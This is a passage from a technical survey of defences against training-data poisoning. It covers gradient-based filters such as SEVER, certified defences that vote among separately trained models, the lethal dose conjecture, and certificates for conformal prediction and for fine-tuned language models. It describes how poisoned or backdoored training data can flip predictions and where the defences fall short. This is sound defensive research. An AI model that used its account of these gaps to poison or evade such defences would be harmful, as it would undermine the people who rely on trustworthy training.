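The false point at x = 1000 escaped trimming because its loss was low, but its large gradient reveals it. The gradients sum to zero at the minimum of an unpenalised loss, so a false point that counteracts 100 clean ones must have a gradient as large as theirs combined. With logistic loss, the fitted weight in this example is about −0.003. The false point's loss is only 0.05, against 0.69 for each clean point, but its gradient has a size of 50, against 0.5.

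Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built a filter on this principle. It works with any learner that minimises an average loss:

1. Fit the model to the current training set.
2. Calculate each point's gradient at the fitted weights, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most, known as the top singular direction.
4. Give each point the score τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)², where gᵢ is its gradient and ḡ the average.
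5. Stop if the total score is no higher than clean data would produce. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every point at or above it, and refit.

With a random threshold, the filter removes each point with a probability proportional to its score. In the example, the false point's score is about 2,500 and each clean point's is 0.25, so the filter always removes the false point and removes each clean point with a probability of 0.01%. As long as the false points account for most of the total score, the filter removes more false points than clean ones on average.

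SEVER's guarantee requires at least (1 − η)n of the n points to be well behaved. At every permitted setting of the weights, the gradients of these points must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and their average must be within σ√η of the population average. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns weights at which the gradient of the population loss is at most of order σ√η, plus the learner's own tolerance. If the loss is convex, it therefore exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most of order σ√η times the radius of the permitted region. Unlike the limits for most older methods, this limit does not grow with the number of features, though the number of examples needed does.

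The theory covers an adversary who can replace points, so it also covers deletion. The protection comes from assuming that the gradients have bounded variance. If their variance in some direction is at most σ², removing any fraction η of them shifts their average in that direction by at most σ√(η/(1 − η)), or about a tenth of σ when η = 1%. When rare examples have very different gradients from the rest, σ has to be large and the guarantee is weak.

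Diakonikolas and colleagues only added points in their experiments. With 1% false points among the Enron emails, the test error was 7.4% with SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% with other filters, compared with 3% on clean data. In a task that predicts how strongly drug molecules act on a protein, 10% false points raised the mean squared error from 1.23 to 1.42 with SEVER and to between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives. SEVER was the best of the methods tested, but a rise of 4.4 percentage points from 1% false points is still more than twice the limit of 2η for a learner that minimises training errors. The tests included attacks that Koh and colleagues had designed to get past common filters, and they suggested that someone should now attack SEVER itself.

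### Efficient learning of linear separators

The same idea has produced the best theoretical results for linear classifiers under malicious noise, in which false examples arrive at random positions in the training sequence. The aim is to find an efficient algorithm that keeps the test error below ε at as high a noise rate as possible. Without conditions on the data, no algorithm can tolerate a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. In 1988, Michael Kearns and Ming Li found an efficient algorithm that tolerates a rate of order ε/p, where p is the number of features. For a target error of 10% and 1,000 features, that is about 0.01%, ignoring constants.

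Later work improved on this by assuming more about the clean data. One common assumption is that the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Normal, exponential and logistic distributions are log-concave. Another common assumption is that the clean points lie at least a margin γ from the boundary.

| Result | Condition on the inputs | Margin | Tolerated noise rate, in order of size |
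|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | None | None | ε/p |
| Long and Servedio | None | γ | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | Log-concave, equal variance in every direction | None | ε |
| Talwar | Mixture of log-concave distributions | At least of order log(1/ε)/√p | γ |
| Shen (2025) | Mixture of log-concave distributions | At least of order log(1/ε)/√p | A constant |

Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long designed an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round it keeps only the examples in a narrow band around the current boundary, where the remaining mistakes lie. It gives each of these examples a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted data vary no more in the relevant directions than clean data would. It then minimises the weighted hinge loss and narrows the band. The weighting is similar to SEVER's filter, but it can partly discount a point instead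 of removing it.

Shen (2021) proved in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* that this algorithm needs on the order of p/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the original analysis required a number that grew as p³. The paper also extends the guarantee to nasty noise, where the adversary erases clean examples of its choice, and the algorithm still tolerates a noise rate of order ε. However, the learner must be able to collect a new sample in every round, which many earlier results for nasty noise did not require.

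In all these results except the last, the tolerated noise rate shrinks with either the target error or the margin. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025; first released in 2024) removes both limits by adding one round of weighting the points to Talwar's analysis of hinge loss. Talwar's learner tolerates only a noise rate of order γ because aligned false points can pull the classifier's weights with a force of ηn, against a force of order γn from the clean points.

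Weighting limits the pull of points that line up. Let qᵢ be the weights, and let V be the largest weighted average of (u · x)² that they allow in any direction u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the false points' pull along u is at most

Σ qᵢ |u · xᵢ| ≤ √(Σ qᵢ) · √(Σ qᵢ (u · xᵢ)²) ≤ √(ηn) · √(nV) = n√(ηV),

with the sums running over the false points. Under Shen's conditions, V is of order γ², so the pull is at most of order nγ√η. The clean points' force is also proportional to nγ, so both n and γ cancel, and what remains is a condition on η alone.

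The conditions are severe. The inputs must come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions, each with a variance of at most 1/p in every direction and a centre within 2γ of the origin. The margin must be at least 16 log(2/ε)/√p, so for a target error of 1%, every clean point must be at least 85 of its distribution's standard deviations from the boundary. In the datasets that Suya and colleagues attacked, even the means of the two classes were less than ten standard deviations apart.

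The proven noise tolerance is also tiny, at 1/2³², or about one false example in four billion. With 1,000 features, a target error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 14 trillion examples, of which some 3,300 could be false. Shen did little to improve the constants, but says this approach cannot get close to the theoretical maximum of one half. The result shows that an efficient learner's tolerance need not shrink to zero as the target error falls, but it gives no usable guarantee for a real dataset and does not cover an adversary who deletes chosen examples.

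### Starting from a few verified examples

A learner with some trusted examples can use them, rather than the poisoned data, to estimate what is normal. One early filter trained a model on trusted data alone and rejected any new point that changed the model too much when added. Koh and colleagues point out that a learner with a lot of trusted data could train on that alone, and that it is an open question whether a small amount is enough. Checking examples by hand is also unreliable. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the images that an attacker had subtly altered without changing the label.

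*SAGE* proposes to use a very small verified set that includes confirmed false examples as well as clean ones. For CIFAR-10, it contains 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two false ones. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns each image into a list of features, and the method measures how similar every other training image z is to the verified images zⱼ. It then estimates the probability that z is false as

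Σ exp(τ · sim(z, zⱼ)) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(z, zⱼ)),

where gⱼ is 1 for a verified false image and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate. The method discards z if the result is at least one half. Since there are only two false images among the 22, each has to count on average at least ten times as much as a clean one.

The main tests used three targeted attacks that altered 500 of the 50,000 training images. Two of these attacks succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without a defence and at most 5% of the time after cleaning. The method found at least 480 of the 500 altered images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, at most 2% of the training set, but between a third and a half of these were clean.

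A competing filter, EPIC, did about as well against one of these attacks, but it discarded some 20,000 images, around 40% of the training set, and fewer than 100 of those were false. Another, FLARE, suppressed hidden triggers but left networks only 46% to 55% accurate. These comparisons come from the paper that proposed the new method.

When the network was trained from scratch, accuracy was about 95% without a defence and 90% after cleaning. Cleaning removed fewer than 1,000 images, which should not lower accuracy by five points, and a rival filter that removed fewer than 250 also ended at about 90%. The drop is therefore more likely to come from some difference in training than from the discarded images.

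The choice of verified clean images mattered more than their number. When the verified images were chosen at random instead of two from each class, the filter discarded about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as with the balanced set. Images from a class with no verified example look suspicious because nothing in the verified set resembles them, and rare kinds of image within a class may face the same problem.

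None of the attackers adapted to the defence. The paper discusses how they might, such as by making the false images less alike so that two verified ones no longer represent the rest, but leaves the experiments to future work. It also does not test what happens if a false image ends up in the verified clean set, or how well the method works against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy.

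## Voting among separately trained models, and other proven guarantees

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate rules this out for attacks up to a stated size, because it is a proof that covers all of them. The best-known certificates for neural networks come from training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote.

### Deep partition aggregation

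Levine and Feizi call their method deep partition aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Compute a number from each training example by a fixed rule, called a hash function, and use it to assign the example to one of m parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by m.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the examples in sorted order, so that the model depends only on which examples the part contains.
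3. For a test input, let each model vote for a class and predict the class with the most votes. A fixed order of the classes breaks ties.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the learner put the first thousand examples in one part, the next thousand in another and so on, deleting one early example would shift all the later ones and could change every model.

The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose class A wins with a votes and a rival B has b. An insertion or deletion changes the contents of one part, so only that part's model can change its vote. At worst, the model switches from A to B, which reduces A's lead by two. After k insertions and deletions, the lead is therefore at least

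a − b − 2k,

and A still wins if this is above zero for every rival (or equal to zero, for rivals that lose ties to A).

If 600 of 1,000 models vote for A and 250 vote for its strongest rival, 174 insertions or deletions can at worst narrow the vote to 426 to 424. One more can produce a tie at 425, so the prediction is guaranteed to withstand 174 insertions or deletions if ties go against A. Altering an example's features can move it to another part and so affect two models, which reduces the guarantee to 87 alterations. Changing a label affects only one model, because the sum of the pixel values doesn't depend on the label, so the guarantee covers 174 changed labels.

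The proof holds for any type of model, however much the adversary knows, and it covers deletion as fully as insertion. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers hidden triggers, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on untampered data. But the proof is pessimistic, because it assumes that a single change to a part is always enough to make that part's model vote for the rival, although most deletions would not change the vote.

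### The price in accuracy

Each model learns from only 1/m of the data. The table shows how this affects accuracy without any attack. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated by half the test images |
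|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting makes up for much, but not all, of the single models' weakness, because their mistakes are spread over different classes. The networks that Lu and colleagues trained on complete datasets reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Voting falls further behind them on CIFAR-10, partly because Lu and colleagues used a stronger type of network.

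No prediction can be guaranteed against more than m/2 changes, because that many can turn a unanimous vote into a tie. Guarding against more changes therefore requires more parts, but more parts mean weaker models and smaller leads. For MNIST, 448 changes are 0.75% of the training set, and for CIFAR-10, nine changes are 0.018%.

These guarantees are lower limits, whereas the searches for damaging deletions gave upper limits. Ilyas and colleagues had to delete 200 or more CIFAR-10 images, or relabel 35, to flip half of an ordinary network's predictions. Only the voting learner has a proof, and it covers far fewer changes.

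### Overlapping parts

An adversary who controls a model's vote can cut the winner's lead over a rival by two votes if the model was voting for the winner, by one if it was voting for a third class, and by none if it was already voting for the rival. Under partition aggregation, the adversary can choose to corrupt parts whose models vote for the winner. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, made this harder by using each example to train several models.

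Their method splits the data into m·d pieces and builds m·d overlapping training sets of d pieces each, so each piece appears in d sets. Each model still learns from 1/m of the data. With m = 50 and d = 32 there are 1,600 models, and one changed example can affect 32 of them, the same 2% of the vote as before. However, those 32 models seldom agree. If 20 of them vote for the winner, eight for the rival and four for other classes, corrupting all 32 reduces the lead by 2 × 20 + 4 = 44 votes instead of 64. The certificate calculates this figure for every piece, adds up the k largest and compares the sum with the lead.

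The table gives the certified share, which is the share of test images that are classified correctly and would still be under any attack with the stated number of insertions and deletions. Finite aggregation used d = 32, except on CIFAR-10 with m = 250, where d = 16.

| Dataset and m | Changes | Partition aggregation | Finite aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 100 | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 200 | 86.5% | 88.5% |
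| MNIST, 1,200 | 400 | 61.8% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 58.1% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 10 | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 20 | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 50 | 13.6% | 15.8% |

Accuracy without an attack stayed almost the same. Training takes more computation, because the learner has to train d times as many models, each on as much data as before. On MNIST that meant training 38,400 models instead of 1,200, for a gain of at most about three percentage points.

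### Run-off votes

In a plain vote, models that vote for a third class don't affect which of the top two classes wins. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of those two classes it scored higher. Each model gives every class a score, so even a model that first voted for "frog" can vote between "cat" and "dog".

Suppose 400 of 1,000 models vote for "cat", 300 vote for "dog", and the other 300 split evenly over eight other classes. In a plain vote, "cat" leads by 100 and still wins if any 49 votes change. If 220 of the 300 models that chose neither prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the run-off 620 to 380, and 120 votes would have to change to produce a tie.

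The adversary has other routes, and the certificate has to cover the one that needs the fewest changes. The adversary could eliminate "cat" in the first round by lifting two other classes above it, which takes at least 181 changes in this example. It could also replace "dog" in the run-off with a class that would beat "cat". Lifting another class level with "dog" takes at least 131 changes, not counting any changes to the run-off itself. The prediction therefore tolerates 119 changes, more than twice as many as before, and no extra models have to be trained.

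In experiments, the run-off raised finite aggregation's certified share by up to 4.8 points on MNIST and 4.7 on CIFAR-10. In some cases, partition aggregation with a run-off did better than finite aggregation with a plain vote, with about 1/32 as much training. The run-off can slightly lower accuracy when there is no attack, because it relies on the scores of models that rank neither finalist first.

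### Random subsets

Bagging, an older method for improving accuracy, trains each model on a random subset of the data. Chen and colleagues prove certificates for subsets of s examples drawn from the n training examples with or without replacement, and for binomial selection, which includes each example independently with probability s/n. In all three cases, the prediction is the class that would win a vote among models trained on every possible subset, with each vote weighted by the probability of drawing that subset.

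Let q be the probability that a subset contains at least one of k altered examples. With replacement,

q = 1 − (1 − k/n)^s.

At worst, every affected model switches its vote from the winner to the rival, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than 2q of the vote. If examples are only deleted, a lead of more than q is enough. The learner can still draw exactly those subsets that contain none of the deleted examples. The winner may lose the votes that came from the other subsets, up to a share q, but the rival gains no votes, and rescaling the remaining votes affects both classes equally.

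With n = 50,000, s = 1,000 and k = 10, q is 18%. The winner needs a lead of 36% of the vote to survive ten alterations, 22% to survive ten insertions and 18% to survive ten deletions. Partition aggregation with 50 parts also trains each model on about 1,000 examples, but its winner needs a lead of 40% to survive ten insertions or deletions, and 80% to survive ten alterations that each affect two parts.

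By this calculation, random subsets should give the better guarantee, especially against an adversary who can only delete. But nobody can train a model on every subset, so the learner has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models and reduce the estimated lead to allow for sampling error. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over many predictions.

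Wang and colleagues compared published results on CIFAR-10. Partition aggregation had a certified share of over 46% for ten false examples and about 34% for 20, using whichever number of parts did better in each case. The figures for random subsets were below 40% and 25%, with an error rate of 0.1%. The comparison is fair for insertions, but the methods based on random subsets also count an alteration as a single change.

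### When only the labels can change

If the adversary can change labels but not images, the learner can safely use every image as long as it ignores the labels. Levine and Feizi let all the models share features learned from the full set of images without labels, then gave each model only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and for half of the test images it was guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. With the same number of parts, the version that also guards against changes to the images was 44.5% accurate.

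An earlier certificate for labels, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, uses random label noise. According to Levine and Feizi, it is equivalent to flipping each training label with a fixed probability, training on the result and taking the majority over many such runs. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and the learner flips each label with probability 0.4. If an adversary changes one label, any particular noisy labelling becomes at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. If only 1% of the runs originally predict "dog", changing k labels can raise that share to at most 1% × 1.5^k. After nine changes the limit is 38%, so "cat" keeps its majority. Differential privacy uses the same reasoning, and this simple version does not give the tightest possible limit.

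Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, which let them calculate the outcome of the vote without training many models. Half of the CIFAR-10 test images tolerated 175 changed labels, less than half of Levine and Feizi's figure. On MNIST, the noise method tolerated fewer than 200 changes and was less than 60% accurate, while partition aggregation with 3,000 parts tolerated 645 changes and was 93.9% accurate.

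The most extreme result came from telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. Levine and Feizi sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels, then used the labels only to decide which cluster was which digit. This classifier was right on 95.5% of test images, and changing any 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (45.8%) would not have changed any of its predictions.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Labels were so hard to corrupt in that task because the learner needed so little from them. One correct label is enough to name both clusters, and the other 13,006 are backup. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general rule of this kind. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs s clean examples to predict a test point correctly with some fixed probability. Then, according to the conjecture, no learner with n training examples can tolerate more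 than about

n/s

insertions and deletions, up to a constant factor. With that many changes on average, an adversary who knows the distribution of clean data can reduce any learner to guessing. The intuition is that if n/s of the examples are bad, a random sample of s examples contains about one bad example on average.

Partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of this limit. Splitting the training data into parts of about s examples each gives n/s models that are usually right, and each change to the data can affect only one of them.

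The paper proves the rule for some simple tasks. In one, there are c possible inputs, each with its own class, and the learner must learn which class belongs to which input. This takes on the order of c clean examples, and changing a fraction of order 1/c of the data is enough to defeat any learner that treats the class names alike. In another, the label of each input gives no information about the labels of the others, so the learner has to memorise them all. With M inputs, the number of clean examples needed is of order M, and the fraction of data that must be changed is of order 1/M. The paper also proves the rule for classes that follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction.

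The theory of targeted corruption is consistent with the conjecture when some rule in the class is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues found that replacing a fraction η of the training examples can force an error of order d·η, where d is the VC dimension. The error therefore becomes large when η is about 1/d, or n/d of the n examples, and a learner needs on the order of d clean examples to do better than guessing.

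A more general argument compares two data sources, U and V, that require different predictions. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the sources apart. An adversary can make n examples from U look exactly like examples from V by changing δn of them on average. If that many examples are also enough to tell the sources apart, s is of order 1/δ and the adversary's budget is of order n/s, as conjectured.

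This last step fails when labels are very noisy. Suppose a learner must predict the more likely side of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The distance between this coin and one that lands tails 51% of the time is 0.02, so 1/δ is 50. But picking the right side with 90% probability takes about 4,100 tosses. With a million tosses, n/s is about 240, yet a learner that counts heads and tails withstands almost 20,000 insertions or deletions. The ratio of the second number to the first grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair, so multiplying by a constant cannot fix the rule. The conjecture therefore needs a restriction, perhaps to tasks in which labels are nearly certain. On this coin, partition aggregation would be far from optimal, because it divides the million tosses into small samples and discards the size of each majority.

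The conjecture is useful for ordinary image tasks, where the labels are mostly clear. It implies that halving the number of examples a learner needs should double the number of changes a vote can withstand. Wang and colleagues tested this by using better data augmentation in partition aggregation, so that the models learned more from each image. The number of changes tolerated doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on a traffic-sign dataset, with no loss of accuracy.

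Wang and colleagues also looked at nearest-neighbour defences, which had been much more robust than partition aggregation in an earlier comparison. If the conjecture holds, a stronger defence must involve a more data-efficient learner. They extracted a learner from the nearest-neighbour defences and used it in partition aggregation, which was then similarly robust.

### One budget for the whole test set

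The certified share is calculated as if the adversary had a fresh budget for every test image, but an attack on overall accuracy has one budget for all of them. A collective certificate assumes this single budget.

Suppose five models vote on three test images, each with two possible classes. Models 1, 2 and 3 are right about image A, models 3, 4 and 5 about image B, and models 1, 2 and 4 about image C. The vote on each image is correct by three to two, so an adversary who controls one model can flip any one of them, and the certified share is zero. But no single model is in all three majorities, so the adversary can flip at most two images at once, and accuracy cannot fall below one third.

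For a budget of one change, the learner can calculate the collective guarantee by checking each part in turn. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was right on 70.15% of test images. Wang and colleagues found a certified share of 67.85% using separate certificates and a guaranteed accuracy of 68.79% using the collective guarantee. One insertion or deletion can therefore lower accuracy by at most 1.36 points, compared with a limit of 2.30 points from the separate certificates. For ten changes, there are about ten billion sets of parts to check, so larger budgets need a more efficient search or a looser limit.

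### Bounds on every model that training could produce

Voting requires a new way of training. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead follow the ordinary training of a single network and calculate a range for each parameter that contains every value an attack could produce. At the start, every range is a single number, the parameter's initial value. For each batch of examples, the method does the following:

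1. For every example, calculate lower and upper limits on each coordinate of the gradient, given that the parameters may lie anywhere in their current ranges.
2. For each coordinate, assume that the adversary has tampered with the k examples in the batch that could move it furthest.
3. Use the resulting limits on the average gradient to update the lower and upper ends of every range.

To certify a prediction, the method then checks that every network within the final ranges gives the same answer. If the adversary can insert any example, training also has to clip the gradients, because otherwise one example could move a parameter by any amount. With a clipping limit of 1, a batch of 100 and five replaced examples, each coordinate of the average gradient can shift by at most 2 × 5/100 = 0.1. At a step size of 0.02, this widens the parameter's range by 0.002 in each direction at every step.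 The wider ranges also make the next gradients less certain, which widens the ranges further.

The calculation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the ranges soon become too wide to be useful because step 2 picks the worst k examples separately for every parameter, which no real attack can do. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often had to use larger batches and fewer passes through the data than normal. Their budget applies to each batch, so a budget of 100 covers 100 bad examples in every batch.

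The networks in their experiments were small, or the guarantee covered only the last stage of training:

| Task | What the guarantee covers | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | Small changes to the features of 100 records per batch of 10,000 |
| Telling normal from abnormal retinal scans | Retraining the final layers, with 100 units, on a new disease | About 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 |
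| Predicting steering angles from road images | Retraining final layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | Small changes to 300 labels per batch |

For the retinal scans, about 600 wrong labels lower the guaranteed accuracy to the network's accuracy before it was trained on the new disease. On MNIST, with only labels changed, the method gave better guarantees than random label noise when there were few changes. It never did better than partition aggregation with 3,000 models, though it trained only one model.

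A similar proof works for decision trees when training examples are deleted. A decision tree splits the data by a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email has more than three promotional words, then splits each group again in the same way, and finally gives each group its majority label. Suppose the learner picks the question that leaves the fewest training errors, and the best question leaves four errors while the next best leaves 15. Deleting an example removes at most one error from either count and never adds any. After five deletions, the best question still leaves at most four errors and the other at least ten, so the learner picks the same question as before. If the test email falls in a group with 38 spam messages and three legitimate ones, at least 33 spam messages remain, so the prediction is certain to stay "spam".

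With 11 deletions, the two questions can tie at four errors. The proof must then cover both possible trees, and it succeeds only if they agree on the test email. In deeper trees, each level can add more possibilities, so the calculation either becomes very large or has to merge several cases into one looser limit. Insertion is harder because a new example can contain any features and make new questions possible.

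### Prediction sets and generated text

Recent work has extended voting to systems that return more than one class. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores how well each class fits the input and keeps the classes that score above a threshold, set with separate calibration data. An adversary can tamper with the training data, the calibration data or both.

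Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, partition both the training data and the calibration data. Models trained on separate parts vote, and the share of votes for a class determines its score. Each part of the calibration data gives its own threshold and set of classes. With ten calibration parts and a coverage target of 90%, the final set includes a class if at least eight of the ten sets include it. The certificates give the number of changes to the data that the final set can withstand before an adversary can add or remove a class.

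A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token affects all those after it, so a certificate for one token holds only if no earlier token can change. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them continues to the next. The guarantee for the whole passage is then the weakest of the guarantees for its tokens.

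A guarantee can cover stability, meaning that the text does not change at all, or validity, meaning that an adversary cannot produce a particular harmful text. Validity is easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models cast eight, seven and five votes for three harmless tokens. Changing one model's vote can change the winner, but making a token with no votes win outright takes six changes. For example, if the adversary takes three votes from each of the two leaders, the new token has six votes and its rivals have five, four and five.

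In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software commands into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter language model, on each. The models had to choose the right tool for a request. For the median request, an adversary would need to change about 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system issue a different valid command. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one processor ran all 500 models in turn. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same model, so tampering with that model's training data could affect every vote.

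Guarantees for free-form answers are much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between answers. With an older OLMo model of the same size, a plain vote guaranteed the first six tokens on average against one change to the dataset, and a run-off vote guaranteed the first eight. Against nine changes, both averages were below one token.

They also calculated collective certificates for batches of 100 prompts, using an integer program that searches for the most damaging way to spread a fixed number of changes over the parts. For the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this raised the share of first tokens guaranteed to stay the same under five changes from 45.2% to 54.4%. The reported gains for validity are far larger. With OLMo and nine changes, the share of prompts safe from a harmful first token rose from 54.8% to 99.0%. However, the printed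 program lets the adversary corrupt only models that already vote for the harmful token, whereas a real attacker would need to corrupt those that don't. If the experiments used that condition, the collective figures for validity are too high.
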